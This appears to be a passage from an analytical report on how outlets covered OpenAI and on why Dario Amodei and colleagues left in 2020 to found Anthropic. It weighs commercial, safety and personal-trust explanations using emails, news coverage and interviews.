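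Someone who read only The Information would have known by late 2022 roughly what investors thought OpenAI was worth and that its ties to Microsoft were looser than the companies advertised, which was useful to a fund manager or a Google executive. Hao's readers learned why the money was causing trouble among people who had joined a nonprofit. Although Hao set out to report on OpenAI's culture, her readers also learned about the Azure credits more than two years before The Information's subscribers did.

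The emails support Hao's account of a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AGI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least "for recruitment purposes". His email suggests that OpenAI's founders expected such a gap almost from the start.

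In some ways neither outlet got to the central dispute over who would control the company. In the 2017 negotiations, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. That September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever compared the danger to the dictatorship that Musk feared Hassabis might create at DeepMind. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

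Money made the question of control urgent. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that donors were interested but investors had a "very large appetite." In the same email he wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that day that building a product would "steal focus from AI research" and that investors might push the lab in the wrong direction. Some of OpenAI's senior researchers resigned in December 2020, three months after Microsoft licensed GPT-3.

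## The departures from OpenAI that led to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 The Information ran a short briefing headlined "OpenAI Research VP, Colleagues Depart for New Project". The vice president was Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set OpenAI's research direction with Sutskever. In a one-line summary under the headline, the outlet noted that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and was "increasingly focused on generating revenue from its research and development efforts". Most readers would have connected this focus on revenue with Amodei's departure, though the outlet did not give it there as his reason for leaving.

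### Did the briefing break the news?

The Information's briefing on the departures was almost certainly not a scoop. OpenAI (2020) announced the exits itself in a notice dated the same day. The briefing appeared at 3:19pm Pacific time, but the notice gives no hour, so the times don't show which came first. The wording suggests that the briefing followed the notice. OpenAI wrote that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning "a new project", and the briefing's headline uses both "colleagues" and "new project". The outlet was also apparently summarizing the afternoon's news, since it posted an item on pay at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase thirteen minutes later, based on figures that the Times had obtained, and one on the Senate's stimulus bill four minutes after that.

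A reporter could have got the story sooner, because OpenAI had told its staff at a meeting earlier that month. But The Information depends on exclusives and would surely have labelled an early story as one.

The item was one of 20 briefings the outlet published between 23 and 30 December. Others covered the opening weekend of a Wonder Woman film and a 15% fall in the shares of FuboTV, a streaming service. This is a crude measure of attention, since every briefing in the list gets a headline and a single line, and it was a holiday week. Still, subscribers commented on three other briefings and not on the one about OpenAI.

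OpenAI's notice was friendly. Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the leavers, and Amodei had thanked him in front of the staff. OpenAI also promoted Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, to run research, product and partnerships together. According to the notice, the leavers had told OpenAI that their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The Information therefore needed no inside knowledge to contrast the project's focus on research with making money.

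OpenAI did not name the colleagues. Users of the forum LessWrong pieced together a list in a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced their exits on Twitter, and Gwern Branwen reported that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had also left. Another user found from LinkedIn profiles that Amodei's sister Daniela had apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. "A handful" may have been accurate in December but too low by the spring.

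### Anthropic's first $124 million

The project became public on 28 May 2021, when Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of investment. The round was 6.5 times the size of an average Series A, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Dario Amodei ran the company, and Daniela Amodei was its president.

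AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that the Amodeis and at least nine others had left OpenAI to start the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation already funded AI safety research.

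Anthropic described itself as a "safety and research" company, while OpenAI called itself "research and deployment". Anthropic said it aimed to make AI systems more reliable and steerable, meaning that people could predict and control what the systems did. It was still open to products, and said in its funding announcement (quoted in Matuschak 2023, *Anthropic AI*) that it would build more capable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people".

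The best-known account of the split, published the same day in the Financial Times, was Waters and Kruppa's *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (2021). Citing two people familiar with the split, they reported that the break followed "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. This wording places the differences after the investment but leaves open whether the investment caused them.

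No report by The Information on Anthropic from January 2021 to November 2022 has been found. That is weak evidence that the outlet didn't cover the company, because it was publishing at least 20 briefings a week and would have run more than 2,000 over those months. It did cover other labs in the week before Anthropic's launch, with one item on Google refusing to give DeepMind more independence, which the Wall Street Journal had reported, and another on Microsoft using OpenAI's technology to help people who can't program write software.

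Few other people were paying attention to Anthropic either. In June 2023 Semafor wrote that it had gone from "virtually unknown" to one of the hottest AI companies within months. But a newsroom that specialised in funding had a story to report. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, it appeared to own $500 million of Anthropic's stock, about four times what the startup had raised in its first round.

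### Did they leave because of the money?

The timing favours the commercial explanation. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and licensed the model to Microsoft in September, and the researchers resigned before the end of the year. The Financial Times's two sources also gave this explanation, and OpenAI said the researchers wanted less product work.

A memo that came to light later is consistent with this account. Hagey (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* that Amodei wrote the long memo in his last weeks at OpenAI and divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, and he put OpenAI in this group. A "public good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and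 25% market.

The memo also limits the explanation, since someone who objected to selling AI would not have reserved a quarter of his ideal company for it. Nor did the founders describe their motive as hostility to business. In a 2022 video that Matuschak quotes, Dario Amodei said the group had been making a "focused bet" inside a larger organisation on making models both bigger and safe, and had concluded that a company devoted entirely to that bet would be better.

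Amodei was blunter in November 2024, saying, "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He also denied that the group had opposed commercialisation, pointing out that they had built GPT-3 and that he had helped to commercialise it. But he conceded that there had been many questions about "exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft". He said the important thing was whether a lab was cautious and honest enough for people to trust it, and whether safety was more than something it talked about "because it helps with recruiting".

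Amodei had reasons to say this. By then Anthropic was selling its own chatbot and had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, as Fortune (2023) reported, so he could hardly say that he had left OpenAI because it took a technology giant's money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admitted in 2026 that Anthropic too struggled to balance safety against commercial pressure. Yet his point about GPT-3 is easy to check and is correct. He helped build the product, so the simplest version of the commercial explanation, that pure researchers left to get away from salesmen, is wrong.

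### Safety and broken promises

Accounts published in 2025 and 2026 give another reason the Microsoft deal mattered. OpenAI's charter has a clause known as "merge and assist", under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and would give that rival its resources. During the negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping this clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman does not remember the confrontation that followed. The story comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* and Tech Brew summarised.

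If that is accurate, OpenAI could no longer keep its most unusual safety promise without Microsoft's permission. Amodei could have accepted the investment but been furious about its terms, which fits both his denial in 2024 and what the Financial Times' sources said in 2021. The dispute was about both safety and whether Altman could be trusted to keep his word.

Karen Hao connects the two in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. She writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously. He therefore saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and what looked like a habit of telling people whatever would win their agreement, as a danger to humanity, though at most companies they would have been ordinary office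 politics.

Hao also explains why it is hard to separate safety research from products at OpenAI. Several projects that later made money began as safety research, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Amodei's team had worked on this method. A safety researcher who saw that work go into a product might complain about commerce and safety together.

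Hagey found much more personal causes. Her account draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. She traces the tension to 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, when Brockman argued at the Amodeis' group house in San Francisco that AI's makers had to tell the whole country what was coming. Amodei preferred to tell the government first. In 2017 OpenAI dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees after Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each person had contributed. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, and Amodei considered quitting because he thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason.

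After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. The New Yorker has since confirmed the second promise with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, though Brockman called it informal.

Other quarrels were about status. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project and was angry at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it, and Daniela Amodei called in the executive Altman had named as his source, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied making the accusation.

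When Altman went to Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Neither condition concerned the API or Microsoft. This is probably the best evidence against the commercial explanation, although Amodei, if he was already planning a company, might have named terms he expected Altman to refuse.

Amodei's most recent explanation is also about trust. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he said there was no point in arguing with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". The May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit added little. According to Parameter, Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with accusations from former associates, including Amodei, and asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes.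 The lawyer was trying to discredit a witness, and the exchange doesn't establish why anyone resigned in 2020.

All of these accounts come from people who now run or work for competing companies, which makes them less reliable. Anthropic's staff call their marketing strategy the "healthy alternative", and a founding story about safety serves it well. Even so, the evidence supports ranking the reasons for the departures. Distrust of Altman and Brockman seems to have made staying impossible, and the disagreement over safety explains why that distrust mattered so much to this group. Both most often came to a head over selling products.

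### What a reporter could have known in December 2020

The Information knew about OpenAI's products. The API and Microsoft's licence were public, and OpenAI mentioned in its notice that the departing employees preferred research.

Safety's role was harder to see, but there were hints. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy. One early commenter in the LessWrong thread, judging only by the names, took the exits of Dario Amodei, Clark and Olah as a sign that OpenAI was becoming worse for AI risk. A briefing writer with a few minutes for each item was unlikely to look for those names. Nobody outside the negotiations could have known about Microsoft's power to block a merger.

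Only insiders could have told a reporter about the distrust. Employees had known about Dario Amodei's exit for weeks, and about a dozen were preparing to leave, so reporters had potential sources. Those leaving had good reason to be careful, though, because Daniela Amodei was leading negotiations with the lawyers over the terms of their departure. Five months later, the Financial Times found two people willing to talk and reported that there had been a disagreement about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment.
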